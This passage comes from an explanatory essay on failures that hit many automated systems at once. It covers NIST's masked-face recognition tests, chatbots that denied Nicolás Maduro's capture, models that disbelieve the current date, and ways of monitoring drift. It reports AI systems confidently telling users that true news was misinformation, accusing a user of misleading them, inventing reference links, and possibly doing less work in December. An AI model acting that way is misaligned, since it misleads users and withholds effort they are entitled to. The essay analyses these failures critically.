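This mistake is a false non-match. NIST calculates its rate as the share of same-person pairs that score below the threshold, so three failures in 1,000 pairs is 0.3%. A false match occurs when photos of two different people reach the threshold. As with the sepsis alerts, raising the threshold reduces one mistake but increases the other, here fewer false matches and more false non-matches, so neither rate means much alone. Most owners set the threshold once and don't change it.

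### 89 algorithms and nine drawn masks

Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka (2020), in *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6A*, tested algorithms that companies and a few universities had sent to NIST between April 2019 and March 2020. They used 6.2 million photos from US government files. About a million were portraits from immigration offices, and the rest were webcam pictures from border crossings. They used software to draw a mask on each border picture and left the portraits bare, to imitate a masked traveller with an old passport photo. They set each threshold so that the algorithm wrongly matched one in 100,000 pairs of unmasked strangers, and kept that threshold for the masked photos.

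Every algorithm that could get worse did. The most accurate ones had refused about 0.3% of genuine travellers, and they refused about 5% with the mask that came up closest to the eyes. Many others that had refused fewer than 1% now refused 20% to 50%. (NIST's press release opens by giving a range of 5% to 50% for "even the best" algorithms, which mixes up the two groups.)

The full results varied widely between algorithms. Eight of the 89 had refused more than half of genuine travellers even without masks, so they are of little use for measuring the effect of masks. Of the other 81, 28 refused more than half when the traveller wore a wide, light-blue mask at the normal height, and nine refused fewer than 10%. The median refusal rate across all 89 algorithms rose from about 1.2% to about 40%. At a border post with 10,000 travellers a day, that is a rise from about 120 wrongful refusals a day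 to about 4,000.

| Developer of the algorithm | Refused, no mask | Refused, mask below the nose | Refused, mask at normal height |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deepglint | 0.39% | 0.77% | 2.4% |
| Paravision | 0.88% | 1.2% | 2.8% |
| Dahua | 0.38% | 3.3% | 17.8% |
| Tevian | 0.61% | 9.6% | 50.4% |
| Idemia | 1.1% | 20.5% | 64.7% |
| CTBC Bank | 1.3% | 15.9% | 74.5% |

Accuracy on unmasked faces poorly predicted accuracy on masked ones. Deepglint's and Dahua's algorithms were almost equally accurate without masks, but Dahua's refused more than seven times as many masked travellers as Deepglint's. Paravision's algorithm had been less accurate than Dahua's on unmasked faces but did far better on masked ones.

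The algorithms also failed at different steps. In a separate check on 10,000 photos with the same kind of mask, CTBC Bank's algorithm produced no template for 79%, probably because it often could not find a face. Idemia's produced a template for more than 99%, so nearly all its refusals happened at the comparison step.

The mask's height, shape and colour also affected refusals. For the median algorithm, the refusal rate rose about tenfold with a mask below the nose, 25-fold at the normal height and 36-fold with the highest mask. Wide masks caused nearly twice as many refusals as round ones, and black masks usually caused more than light blue ones. One algorithm, from Rank One Computing, refused 62% of travellers in a high light-blue mask and 96% in the same mask in black. NIST did not know why colour made a difference.

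### What a drawn mask leaves out

The software shaped each drawn mask to fit the face, whereas real masks come in a few sizes. The drawn masks also had no patterns or logos. A real dark mask can make a camera brighten the whole picture and wash out the area around the eyes, which NIST could not imitate by drawing on old photos. These differences could make real results better or worse than the test suggests. For lack of time, NIST ran only 21 of the algorithms on the highest wide light-blue mask, so the 5% figure comes from those 21.

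The US Department of Homeland Security ran a smaller test in 2020 with real people. The trade magazine Inavate reports that 582 volunteers from 60 countries tried 60 combinations of camera and matching algorithm over ten days. The median combination identified 93% of people without masks and 77% with them, so failures roughly tripled, from 7% to 23%. That increase is far smaller than in NIST's test, but the 7% probably includes many cases where the camera failed to take a usable picture. In the following year's test, three quarters of all errors happened while taking the photo, according to Biometric Update's *DHS Biometric Rally 2021 results show accuracy gains*. Masks made a large difference in the 2020 test, so NIST's result was not just a side effect of drawing them.

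### Refusing travellers or admitting impostors

In the July test, masks reduced false matches slightly in most cases, by less than half. This is probably because a mask on only one of the two photos makes the lists of numbers computed from them less alike, which lowers the scores of strangers as well as those of the real passport holder. Masks therefore made the systems refuse more of the right people without letting in more impostors.

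A border agency would much rather wrongly refuse a traveller than let an impostor through, provided it has a fallback. Normally a refused traveller can look straight at the camera and try again, but a second attempt may not help if the algorithm can't handle masks at all. NIST tested masks worn below the nose because staff could ask people to pull theirs down briefly. That would have solved most of the problem for Deepglint's algorithm, but Idemia's would still have refused one traveller in five, and an officer would have had to check those travellers.

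Masks led face recognition systems to fail in the safer way, by refusing people, only because the stored photo showed a bare face. In November 2020, *Ongoing Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 6B* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020) also covered pairs of photos in which both faces were masked, as when an airport photographs a masked passenger at check-in and again at the gate. With the same threshold, most algorithms produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches. At the upper end, one pair of strangers in 1,000 would match instead of one in 100,000. Across the 200 million pairs of strangers tested, that would raise the number of false matches from about 2,000 to about 200,000.

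Many algorithms refused fewer genuine travellers when both photos showed masks, which fits the same explanation. If two lists both partly describe a mask, they are more alike whoever is wearing it, so all the scores go up. An owner who tracked only refusals would think the system had improved.

Two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept their false match rates roughly constant regardless of which photos showed masks. NIST outlined one way to do this, in which the program first checks for a mask, stores one template for the whole face and another for the area around the eyes, and compares whole faces only when neither is masked.

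### An omission in common

Like the programmers who stored the year as two digits, the developers of separate face recognition programs made the same assumption, in this case that a cooperative traveller shows the whole face. This assumption had nearly always been true of passport and access-control photos, so a developer who trained and tested on such photos would have had no reason to notice the flaw.

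This explanation is a good inference, but NIST tested the algorithms without examining their inner workings or training photos. Mei Ngan, who led the work, said that none of the algorithms "were designed to handle face masks", which does not establish what photos the developers had used.

Normal-height masks left enough of the face visible for software to recognise most travellers. Deepglint's algorithm recognised 97.6% of travellers wearing them, so an algorithm that rejected 40% of the same travellers failed mostly because it did not use information still in the photos.

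Some developers may also have shared code. AlphaSSTG and the ride-hailing company DiDi submitted algorithms whose rates of failure to produce a template matched to three decimal places for all 18 kinds of mask in one of NIST's tables, so they very likely used the same software to find faces. Shared face-finding software can't explain the wider failure, because the two algorithms otherwise behaved differently. AlphaSSTG's refused everyone even without a mask, while DiDi's refused 0.5% without a mask and 9.9% with one. But the match does show that algorithms from different companies don't necessarily run different code.

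If training data were the cause, developers who had seen more masks should have done better. The Japanese company NEC explained its success this way after its algorithm identified 98.7% of masked people with the best camera in one of the Homeland Security tests. Its technology chief in America said in Biometric Update's *NEC America explains top biometric accuracy finish for masked faces* that people in Japan and parts of Asia had commonly worn masks since the 2009 flu pandemic or earlier. NEC was promoting its product, however, and in NIST's test, CTBC Bank of Taiwan had one of the worst results among algorithms that worked on bare faces, so coming from a place where masks were familiar was not enough.

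### How long the repair took

The November report added 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. Their median refusal rate for masked faces was about 25% lower than that of the older ones, equivalent to a drop from 40% to 30%. Some developers cut their refusal rates by as much as a factor of ten. Other algorithms that were accurate on bare faces still refused 10% to 40% of masked travellers. NIST did not know which developers had worked on recognizing masked faces, so the 25% figure includes both those who had and those who had not.

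In November, the best algorithms rejected 2.4% to 5% of masked travellers, against 0.3% to 0.5% of travellers without masks. The researchers compared this with the best results on unmasked faces in mid-2017. *Evaluation of Face Recognition Accuracy for Subjects Potentially Wearing Face Masks* (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), a set of conference slides from October, put the setback at two to three years.

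The fastest repair in 2020 was probably to change supplier. The algorithm Deepglint submitted to NIST in November 2019 had an error rate of 2.4% on masked faces, as good as the best results a year later. But system owners had no easy way to find this out in April 2020. When NIST published its results in July, it knew of no other large, independent public test of masked faces.

The newest NIST figures come second-hand from Neurotechnology, a developer that takes part in the tests and reports its own ranking. Its *FRVT 1:1 Verification* gives the lowest refusal rates in March 2023 as 0.72% with masks and 0.15% without. Its *FRTE Face Masks Effects* gives 0.60% and 0.13% for that December. The best algorithm on masked faces was then about as accurate as the 21st best had been on bare faces in July 2020. Nearly four years after the pandemic began, the lowest refusal rate was still more than four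 times as high with masks as without.

(Neurotechnology says these figures allow one false match in a million, while NIST's 2020 reports allowed one in 100,000. This may be a slip, because its March page says the mask test used a different setting from another border test and then gives the same number for both. If the stricter setting is right, the improvement since 2020 is larger than it looks.)

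NIST's own written reports on masks stopped much earlier. It had planned a third report, on searching a whole database for a masked face, for early 2021, but *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT)*, a NIST overview page last updated in March 2025, still lists the November 2020 report as its news on masks.

All these dates are for algorithms that developers sent to a laboratory. A passport gate runs the version its owner last installed, so a gate with an algorithm from 2019 would have kept refusing masked travellers at the same rate, however good the newest algorithms were.

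## Chatbots and the capture of Nicolás Maduro

Developers could have trained face recognition programs on masked faces before 2020, but they cannot train a chatbot on news that has not happened yet. Early on Saturday 3 January 2026, the United States attacked Venezuela, captured its president, Nicolás Maduro, and flew him out of the country. According to Fortune (2026), President Donald Trump announced the operation on social media hours after the attack.

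Later that day Brian Barrett, the executive editor of Wired, asked several AI services about the raid. ChatGPT answered "That didn't happen" and said that sensational headlines or misinformation on social media might have caused the confusion. The AI search service Perplexity answered that no credible reporting supported the premise of the question and that Maduro was still president as of late 2025.

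Claude and Google's chatbot answered correctly. All four results appear in a blog post by Gary Marcus, *Why ChatGPT can't be trusted with breaking news*. Marcus is a cognitive scientist and a well-known critic of language models, and Barrett had asked him to explain the errors. The two correct services must have searched the web, because no training data could have covered a raid that was a few hours old.

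Two of the four services failed on the same morning when one journalist asked them about the same event. The test was small, and nobody has published how many people asked these services about Maduro that day or how many got the wrong answer.

### The knowledge cutoff and the decision to search

A language model's knowledge cutoff is the date its training data end. The version of ChatGPT that Wired used had a cutoff of September 2024, about 15 months before the raid, according to *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026), a Columbia Journalism Review article from the Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University.

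All the big chatbots can now get round the cutoff by searching the web, but they don't search for every question, because searching costs money and makes the user wait. The process runs roughly like this:

1. An automatic router estimates from the question and its context whether the answer needs fresh information.
2. If the router chooses to search, the system fetches web pages and adds their text to the question.
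3. The model writes its answer from those pages and from what it learned in training.
4. If the router chooses not to search, the model writes its answer from training alone.

The companies don't disclose how their routers work, and the Tow Center thinks the rules probably change all the time. Spencer Hart of the technology magazine Stuff calls web search a patch that works only if the AI triggers it.

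The choice is hard because the wording of a question often doesn't show that the answer has changed. For twelve years the answer to "Who is the Pope?" was Francis, so a router could reasonably have treated it as a question to answer from memory. Shortly after Pope Leo's election in 2025, all the main AI assistants still answered Francis, according to Status-Q's *Fake (AI) News*, a blog post about a study by European public broadcasters. Microsoft's Copilot named Francis as Pope and mentioned in the same answer that he was dead.

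The Pope question is a clearer common-mode failure than Maduro's capture because every assistant the post mentions got it wrong. In the European Broadcasting Union's study *News Integrity in AI Assistants*, journalists graded more than 3,000 answers and found major accuracy problems in a fifth of them. Those problems include invented facts as well as outdated ones, so the figure doesn't show how often the training cutoff was the cause.

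Several chatbots had also failed together in July 2024. Within about nine days, Donald Trump survived an assassination attempt and President Joe Biden dropped out of the election. Landymore reported in *Leading AI Chatbots Stumped When Asked About Biden's Decision to Drop Out* that some chatbots gave outdated or inaccurate answers and others declined to answer. Declining is safer because it leads the reader to check a news source.

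### The retests

On 5 January, two days after the raid, the Tow Center put Wired's question to ChatGPT again. This time ChatGPT searched the web and answered correctly. The researchers reasoned that OpenAI was unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so if outdated training data alone had caused the first error, the second answer should also have been wrong. They concluded that the error occurred because ChatGPT was inconsistent about when it searched.

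This shows that stale memory was not enough to cause the error, but it doesn't explain why the router changed its choice. Marcus tried ChatGPT a couple of hours after Barrett did and found the problem gone. He suspected that OpenAI had patched it by hand, but offered no direct evidence. The router might also have reacted to the flood of news stories, or given different users different results all along.

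Republic World's *How AI Has Skewed Narrative of Venezuelan President Nicolas Maduro’s Capture* (2026) suggests that the fault persisted. The Indian news site published its own test, which used a slightly different question, on the same day as the Tow Center's retest. Gemini, Grok and Perplexity confirmed the capture. ChatGPT drew on news articles and social media posts but presented them as speculation and rejected the premise. When later asked whether the capture was legal, it answered that the event was fictitious and that Trump was not the sitting US president.

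| When | Who asked | ChatGPT | Perplexity | Google's Gemini | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 January, hours after the raid | Wired | wrong | wrong | right | Claude right |
| About two hours later | Marcus | right | – | – | – |
| 5 January | CJR | right | – | – | – |
| Published 5 January | Republic World | doubtful, then wrong | right | right | Grok right |

The Republic World result complicates the Tow Center's explanation. ChatGPT apparently had the news reports in its context and still treated the event as doubtful, so routing every question to search would not have prevented that error.

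Republic World blamed a knowledge cutoff of 31 August 2025, but that can't explain the answer about the presidency, since Trump took office in January 2025. A model whose training data ended in September 2024, like the one Wired used, could have given that answer. So could a newer model trained on far more text from the Biden years than from the few months after them.

The problem may have lasted much longer for some users. *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot* (2026), an April post on the blog In That Howling Infinite, reproduces a long conversation in which ChatGPT disputed the capture.

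### Expected behaviour or a defect

Perplexity spokesperson Jesse Dwyer told Wired that the system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". The Tow Center took this to mean that something in the wording or context had led the system to use less computing power on it, so the answer could have come from old data. If so, the cause was a filter for suspicious requests that misclassified a journalist's question about real news.

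Wired described the wrong answers as "expected behavior" for models with a knowledge cutoff. The Tow Center objected that this shifts responsibility to users, who can't see how the router has classified their question. In their marketing, OpenAI promised that ChatGPT would decide whether to search based on the question, and Perplexity promised content from the web "in real time". The Tow Center argued that when such a service doesn't search for an obvious question about current events, the result is "a product defect".

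The Tow Center has the stronger case. Wired's description is fair for a language model on its own, but Barrett was using a product whose makers had added search to deal with the cutoff. The tone of the answers made matters worse. Saying that the model had no information after 2024 would have been harmless, but the chatbots told well-informed readers that they had probably fallen for misinformation.

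### Models that get the year wrong

A model's parameters stop changing when training ends, so it can get today's date only from its input. In *Time craziness from the past* (2025), a thread on Google's developer forum, a user reported that Gemini 2.5 kept giving the date as May 2024 after being told it was 29 March 2025, and that it called a screenshot of the user's phone "hypothetical".

Other users compared two deployments of the same model in *Gemini 2.5 is convinced it is 2024*. The model gave the right date in Google's consumer app and the wrong one in AI Studio, Google's site for developers. One person replied that the app had tools for looking up the date and that the error in AI Studio was expected behaviour.

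The best-known case came in November 2025, when the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy tried Gemini 3 a day before its release. Its training data ran only through 2024, and at first it had no internet connection, according to Digital Watch's *Gemini 3 struggles to accept the year 2025*. The Hans India's *Gemini 3 Gets Humbled After Google Search Corrects Its Confusion* reports that the model rejected each piece of evidence that the year was 2025 and accused Karpathy of trying to mislead it. Once it could search the web, it gave the right year and apologised.

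Later tests of Gemini 3 showed that a model can need more than the date or a search engine. *Gemini 3 is Evaluation-Paranoid and Contaminated* (2025) describes a newsletter writer using the model to edit nonfiction. The hidden instructions at the start of the conversation gave the correct date, 18 November 2025. In its written reasoning, the model still treated the newsletter as "a purely fictional scenario" and could not confirm that GPT-5, which OpenAI had released that August, existed.

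Search results didn't fully solve the problem either. *Gemini's Hypothetical Present*, a February 2026 post, describes asking Gemini 3 Pro who led the US Department of War. The model correctly answered Pete Hegseth, but its reasoning had flagged news pages from 2026 as a sign of "alternate reality or satire". In other conversations, it treated the search results as a simulation or a test. It nearly always reached a reasonable answer, so the visible harm was mostly wasted time.

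A likely reason is that nearly everything a model has read about the years after its cutoff is forecast or fiction. A real news story dated 2026 therefore resembles the invented ones in the model's training data.

Researchers at Google DeepMind traced the habit to one stage of training. In 2026 they measured "date confusion" with 800 prompts that asked Gemini to summarise documents dated 2026. They suspected supervised fine-tuning, a late stage in which a model learns to imitate sample answers. To test this, they took 10,000 fine-tuning prompts from Olmo, an openly published model without the problem, and used them to train a version of Gemini 3 Flash that had not yet been fine-tuned.

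The trained model had date confusion when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the sample answers, but largely did not when the answers came from Olmo's own data. The prompts were the same both times, so most of the effect came from the answers. When the researchers mixed the two sets at random, date confusion rose smoothly with the share of Gemini answers.

They then looked at the prompts that mention dates, roughly 5% to 10% of the total. Gemini's answers to these prompts alone were enough to produce date confusion, and replacing only these answers with Olmo's removed it. Deleting the prompts had almost no effect. The researchers think the habit is consistent enough with the rest of Gemini's answers that the model can learn it without the date prompts. They could not tell whether the model was generalising from milder versions of the habit or had picked up a broader Gemini-like character that includes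 it. Either way, a developer may have to replace bad examples instead of only removing them.

The flaw may not be limited to Google's models. A commenter on the post ran a quick test on some openly available models and found date disbelief in Google's Gemma models, but not much more than in Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba.

Google's AI search answers also denied for a time that it was 2025. Search Engine World's *According to Google AI* (2025) includes a 30 May note that Google had fixed the error.

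### The December guess

In late 2023 users complained that ChatGPT had become lazy and was leaving tasks unfinished. One guess was that the model was given the current date and had learned from its training text that people do less work in December. If so, the date alone would have changed how every copy behaved on the same day, as with Y2K but without an arithmetic error.

Rob Lynch, a developer, tested the guess on GPT-4 Turbo, the model that OpenAI sold to programmers. Lynch gave it the same coding task many times, with instructions that set the date in either May or December. According to the blog of Simon Willison, a programmer, the average answer was 4,298 characters long in "May" and 4,086 in "December", with 477 answers for each month. If the date made no difference, a drop that large, about 5%, would arise by chance less than once in four million tries.

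The calculation covered only one task and does not show why the answers were shorter. SlashGear's *Here Is The Reason Behind ChatGPT's Lazy Responses* notes that Lynch had not tested ChatGPT itself and that another researcher disputed the theory. A 5% cut in length would also hardly explain the complaints. Semafor's *Is ChatGPT getting lazier over the holidays?* reported that users had noticed refusals after Thanksgiving, which fell on 23 November, and described the winter-break theory as unproven. OpenAI acknowledged the complaints, said the change was not intentional and promised to look into it.

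### Tests on fresh news in 2026

From February 2026, reporters at the fact-checking charity Full Fact asked three Gemini models, Grok and ChatGPT a neutral question about each viral claim they covered. They asked just before publishing their own article on the claim, when the chatbots had the least information to draw on, and again afterwards. *Full Fact analysis shows AI chatbots spouting misinformation* (2026) lists 39 major errors from the first five months.

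Of these, 33 came before publication, and in 17 of the 33 at least two of the five models were wrong about the same claim. Four of the five identified an AI-generated image of the Earth as a real photo from the Artemis II space mission. The models sometimes made different mistakes about the same claim. Grok identified an AI-generated picture of a political rally in Wigan as real, while ChatGPT described it as a car boot sale. Full Fact did not say how many claims it had tested in total, so its list can't be used to calculate an error rate or to tell whether the models failed together more often than unrelated models would.

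Full Fact's articles often led the models to correct answers within days. Every model that had been wrong about a fake picture of a broken Ryanair window got it right in the second round. But that round still had six errors, five of which repeated earlier mistakes. In the one new error, Grok withdrew a false quotation attributed to Zohran Mamdani, the mayor of New York, and then denied that he was the mayor.

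OpenAI objected that Full Fact had used the programmers' version, which differs from the ordinary ChatGPT, and had supplied links to social media posts instead of the pictures. Google objected that the Gemini models were out of date, and reported that its website consistently debunked the same claims. But Google ran that check after Full Fact had contacted it, when the fact checks were already online.

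The other large test that month was NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026). The American broadcaster and NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods, chose 15 false stories that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had deliberately spread since December 2025. They wrote two questions about each story. One was neutral, and the other assumed that the story was true, for example by asking why Ukraine had bombed a monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. In mid-July they put all 30 questions to six chatbots with web access.

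The chatbots debunked the stories in roughly 135 of 180 answers, about three-quarters. NPR counted muddled answers as failures. The chatbots let false stories pass unchallenged less often than ordinary search results did. The AI summaries above search results did worse than both, although Google's debunked most of the stories and only Bing's failed on most.

Another NewsGuard audit from earlier that August, *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West* (Lin and Blachez, 2026), found a similar failure rate. Ten Western chatbots failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24% of the time. Seven Chinese chatbots failed 53% of the time, mainly because they often declined to answer.

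These are good results, but they don't measure the error that ChatGPT and Perplexity made on 3 January, when they rejected the surprising but true news of Maduro's capture. Every story in NPR's test was false, so a chatbot that rejected any surprising claim would have done well. A fair test of breaking news would include both real and invented events.

Searching more often also has a drawback, because it gives different chatbots the same live input. A working paper by Morgan Wack, a University of Zurich researcher who spoke to NPR, found more inaccurate answers when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones scarce. These conditions are common in the first hours after an event. In September, Tom's Guide's *Think your AI chatbot is up to date?* (2026) reported that web search had not stopped chatbots from being out of date, and that the newest models were not always the most accurate.

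### When nobody reads the answer

Barrett already knew that US forces had captured Maduro, so he could recognize ChatGPT's denial as an error, and it became a news story. An agent, a model that takes actions such as sending payments or editing files, may pass a wrong conclusion straight to another program before a person can catch it. None of these tests measured what an agent would do after such an error.

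Suppose a newspaper uses an agent to delete false claims from its readers' comments. On the morning of 3 January, readers post that Maduro is in US custody, the agent's model classes this as misinformation, and the agent deletes the comments. By the afternoon the model gives the right answer, as ChatGPT did for Marcus, but the comments stay deleted unless someone restores them.

An error about the date could lead a model to reject valid documents or accept expired ones. An accounts agent that assumes it is still 2024 may hold back a genuine invoice dated February 2026 because the date seems to be in the future. It may also accept a supplier's insurance certificate that expired in June 2025. The supplier will soon complain about the unpaid invoice, but the expired certificate may go unnoticed until there is an accident.

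The reasoning that would reveal the error is often lost when one program passes its result to another. A person who read that 2026 news was "alternate reality or satire" would notice the error at once, but the next program in the chain receives only "approve" or "reject". During the December 2023 complaints, James Zou, a data scientist at Stanford, told CIO Dive that a sudden change in a model's behaviour could "break the rest of your pipeline". Marcus worried most about military planning, where events move quickly and human corrections may be harder to get.

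In *Gemini Pro in Antigravity thinks 2026 is in the future*, a user describes a small case of this kind that has already happened. The user asked Google's coding agent to convert a website to another format. The agent offered to add references for some statements about a war, but every link it supplied was invented and led to a missing page, which the user discovered only by clicking. When the user asked about this, the agent replied that 2026 was in the future. Gemini's ordinary web app found several good, current links for the same statements.

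## Noticing and repairing a failure that hits everyone

The user of Google's coding agent discovered the invented references only by clicking on them. Many of the failures in 2020 were also found because someone noticed something odd. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained about the number of sepsis alerts. Fortune (2020) reported that Instacart's engineers realised they had to retrain their model when its item-finding metric collapsed. By then customers had been ordering things that weren't on the shelf. A company can try to get an earlier warning by checking whether a model's input data have changed, which it can do before anyone knows whether the predictions were right.

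### The population stability index

Lenders usually make this check with the population stability index, or PSI. An analyst divides the values of one input into bins and compares the share of recent cases in each bin (the actual share) with the share in the training data (the expected share):

PSI = sum over all bins of (actual share − expected share) × ln(actual share / expected share)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The two factors in each term always have the same sign, so a bin that has grown can't cancel out one that has shrunk.

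Suppose a bakery's ordering program uses the time of each sale. In the training data, half the customers came before 10 a.m., on their way to work. In the first week of a lockdown, half come in the afternoon:

| Time of sale | Expected share | Actual share | Difference | ln(actual / expected) | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 10 a.m. | 50% | 20% | −0.30 | −0.916 | 0.275 |
| 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
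| After 2 p.m. | 20% | 50% | +0.30 | +0.916 | 0.275 |
| Total | | | | | 0.55 |

The usual rule of thumb, which *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) takes from a credit-scoring textbook, is that a value below 0.1 means no substantial change and a value of 0.25 or more means a substantial one. The bakery's 0.55 is more than twice the 0.25 threshold. These thresholds are conventions, and *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data checks for medical AI, uses 0.2 as its alarm threshold.

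The same review of credit scoring lists two weaknesses. The first is that the alarm level stays the same regardless of the number of cases or bins. With ten bins and only 50 customers, the PSI averages about 0.2 even when nothing has changed, compared with about 0.002 with 5,000 customers. The second is that the PSI is infinite if a bin was empty in the training data, which is awkward because world events tend to create new categories. If the bakery starts home deliveries during the lockdown, for example, the expected share of deliveries is zero, so the PSI becomes infinite.

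### Harmless alarms and silent failures

A high PSI does not mean that predictions have got worse. Suppose the bakery's program is wrong about 2% of morning customers, 5% of midday customers and 20% of afternoon customers. After the shift in the table, its overall error rises from 6.5% to 11.9%. If the morning and afternoon error rates were swapped, the same shift would lower the overall error from 11.9% to 6.5%, and the PSI would still be 0.55. Featurespace described a harmless shift in 2020, when card payments changed sharply but mostly towards ones that its fraud detector could classify easily.

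The index can also stay at zero while a model fails. People can ask a chatbot who governs Venezuela in the same words on 2 January and 4 January, even though the right answer has changed. Checks on inputs alone can't detect a failure when only the right answers change.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) proposes reproducing the shift on old cases whose answers are known. The bakery could take its old sales records, count afternoon sales more heavily until their share matches the lockdown's, and see how the program does on them. The same shift can also come from a fault in the data. If a till had started stamping sales four hours late, sales would also seem to move to the afternoon, and the right repair would be to fix the till, because retraining would teach the program the fault. In experiments with simulated faults, separating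 the two causes generally gave better estimates of both current performance and the gain from a repair. But if the event has changed what afternoon customers buy, the old answers are out of date and the test will be too optimistic.

Other researchers have tried to build alarms that go off only when a change is harmful. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) criticises earlier methods for raising false alarms over harmless changes and presents D3M, a method that provably detects deterioration under certain assumptions.

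Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, applied this idea to foundation models for tables of data. Developers train such a model on millions of artificial tables. A user then gives it rows from a new table with known outcomes, such as past loans and whether the borrowers repaid, and it predicts the outcomes for the other rows without further training.

The detector takes some old cases with known answers and a batch of new cases without answers, then briefly retrains the last part of the model to get the old cases right while changing its original predictions on the new ones. If the new cases resemble the old ones, these aims conflict, and the model does worse on the old cases. If the new cases are unfamiliar, the model can change its predictions for them with little effect on its predictions for the old ones. The detector therefore raises an alarm when the retrained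 model does unusually well on the old cases.

The researchers tested the detector on 14 datasets, seven of which had a shift that cut accuracy by more than about 4.8 percentage points. On six of those seven, the better of two versions raised the alarm at least 99% of the time. Harmless shifts were harder to handle correctly. On one dataset, accuracy rose by 9.4 points after the shift, yet 12 of the 15 rival detectors raised the alarm essentially every time. The new detector did not raise the alarm on that dataset, but it almost always raised a false alarm on two others with harmless shifts.

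These figures somewhat overstate the method's performance, because they use the better version for each dataset and the researchers chose one setting using shifted data, which nobody would have before an event. The researchers also show that a detector of this type can't match its alarms perfectly to harm. They exclude cases in which only the correct answers change, which is a large exclusion for a war or an epidemic.

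A few true answers help a lot. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) combines a small number of them with many estimated ones. Suppose a second model estimates that an accounts program has misfiled 8% of 1,000 invoices. Staff check 50 of them by hand and find 10% misfiled, where the second model had estimated 6% for those 50. Adding the 4-point difference to the 8% gives an estimate of 12%. The method then allows for chance, and raises the alarm only if the lowest plausible error rate exceeds the highest plausible normal rate by more than a chosen margin. With 50 checks the allowance for chance would be wide, so a moderate failure could take a while to detect.

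*Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) points out that the recent detection methods it reviews include no procedure for responding to an alarm.

### Waiting for true outcomes

When the correct answers have changed, a model can't learn the new ones until somebody knows them, so the wait for outcomes limits how quickly it can be repaired.

Electricity forecasters don't wait long for outcomes. The French data that Obst and colleagues used have a reading every half-hour, so forecasters had 48 outcomes by the end of the first day of lockdown.

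Confirming card fraud takes longer because it usually requires an investigator or the cardholder. Nguyen, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2022), in *The Importance of Future Information in Credit Card Fraud Detection*, measured how long the bank took to block a card after the first fraud on it. Only 1% of cards were blocked within an hour and 30% within a day. Most took up to a week or ten days, and cardholders sometimes report a fraud weeks later.

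The delay exists partly because banks have a limited number of investigators, so a shock can lengthen it. If investigators can clear 1,000 alerts a day and 1,500 start arriving, the backlog grows by 500 a day. After ten days a new alert waits five days, just when the bank most needs to know whether its model still works. (The same researchers found that more than 90% of the defrauded accounts had another transaction within a day, and that a model which also looked at those later payments caught more fraud. That gets some answers sooner without hiring anyone.)

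Loan models are the slowest to repair. *Comment* (Gayler, 2006), a reply to an article on the limits of sophisticated models, describes the schedule. Lenders typically wait at least a year for enough borrowers to default. They also need time to collect applications and to build and install the model, so the oldest data are commonly three years old when the model goes into use. The model may then run for another three years, sometimes more than five. A lender that began collecting data in March 2020 could not have had a full year of outcomes before March 2021, and by then the economy had changed again.

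*Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) calls the time between a decision and its outcome the "blind period" and estimates that confirming a suspected problem can take six months or longer.

If a lender's model starts refusing 200 good applicants a month, the lender will never find out whether they would have repaid. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) distinguishes this problem from ordinary delay. If the delay is unrelated to the model's decision or the true outcome, the measured error rate is correct but late. If the model's decisions determine which outcomes become visible, the error rate is biased, and waiting does not fix it. One remedy is to check a random sample of cases regardless of what the model decided, which for a lender means granting some loans its model would refuse.

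### Too little new data, too much old data

When outcomes do arrive, there are too few at first. A week into the lockdown, each of the 48 half-hourly French load models had about 2,800 old examples and seven new ones, only one of which was a Monday. Seven examples were far too few to train on alone, and they would have made up only a quarter of one per cent of a training set that included everything.

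Obst and colleagues tried two compromises besides the self-updating filter. Giving older days steadily less weight reduced the error in the first month of lockdown from 4.83% to 3.94%. The gain was modest, probably because they had chosen the rate of forgetting using the last year of training data, when nothing unusual happened. Fine-tuning worked better, reducing the error to 2.78%, almost as low as with the best self-updating filter. They adjusted the old model's coefficients towards the new data in 50 to 100 small steps, stopping before it lost everything it had learned.

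The food delivery company DoorDash had a similar problem with the forecasts it uses to estimate how many drivers it needs. Cai (2020), in *Retraining Machine Learning Models in the Wake of COVID-19*, explains that demand changed because people were ordering more and more restaurants had joined the service. Data from normal times could not predict either change.

The new pattern also may not last. If a company takes six weeks to collect data and retrain, and the new pattern lasts eight weeks, the retrained model is useful for only two. The French model with the Italian adjustment was worse than the unadjusted one by the second month. Retraining also affects predictions in later years, since a model that uses data from the same week a year earlier would have used lockdown data in spring 2021. Keeping the old model as well is safer, so that it is available when normal patterns return.

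Credit scorers can't retrain quickly, so they try to build models that won't need it. Gayler writes that they prefer simple effects, such as "people with more debt default more", to complicated combinations of factors, because they believe the simple ones stay true for longer. A decision tree may fit past loans better than a weighted sum, but it goes out of date faster. Gayler suggests combining them, using the weighted sum for most of the prediction and the tree to correct the remaining error, which limits the damage if the tree goes wrong.

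### What each fallback needs

While the model is being repaired, its users need something else to rely on.

| Fallback | What it needs | What can go wrong in a world event |
|---|---|---|
| A simple rule, such as "order what sold yesterday" | Someone with the authority to set it | It may depend on the same old pattern |
| An older model | A working copy and engineers who can still run it | It learned from the same past |
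| An expert's correction to the model's output | A few people who know both the model and the market | Nobody has experience of the new situation |
| A person deciding every case | Many trained people at once | Every other user is looking for them too |

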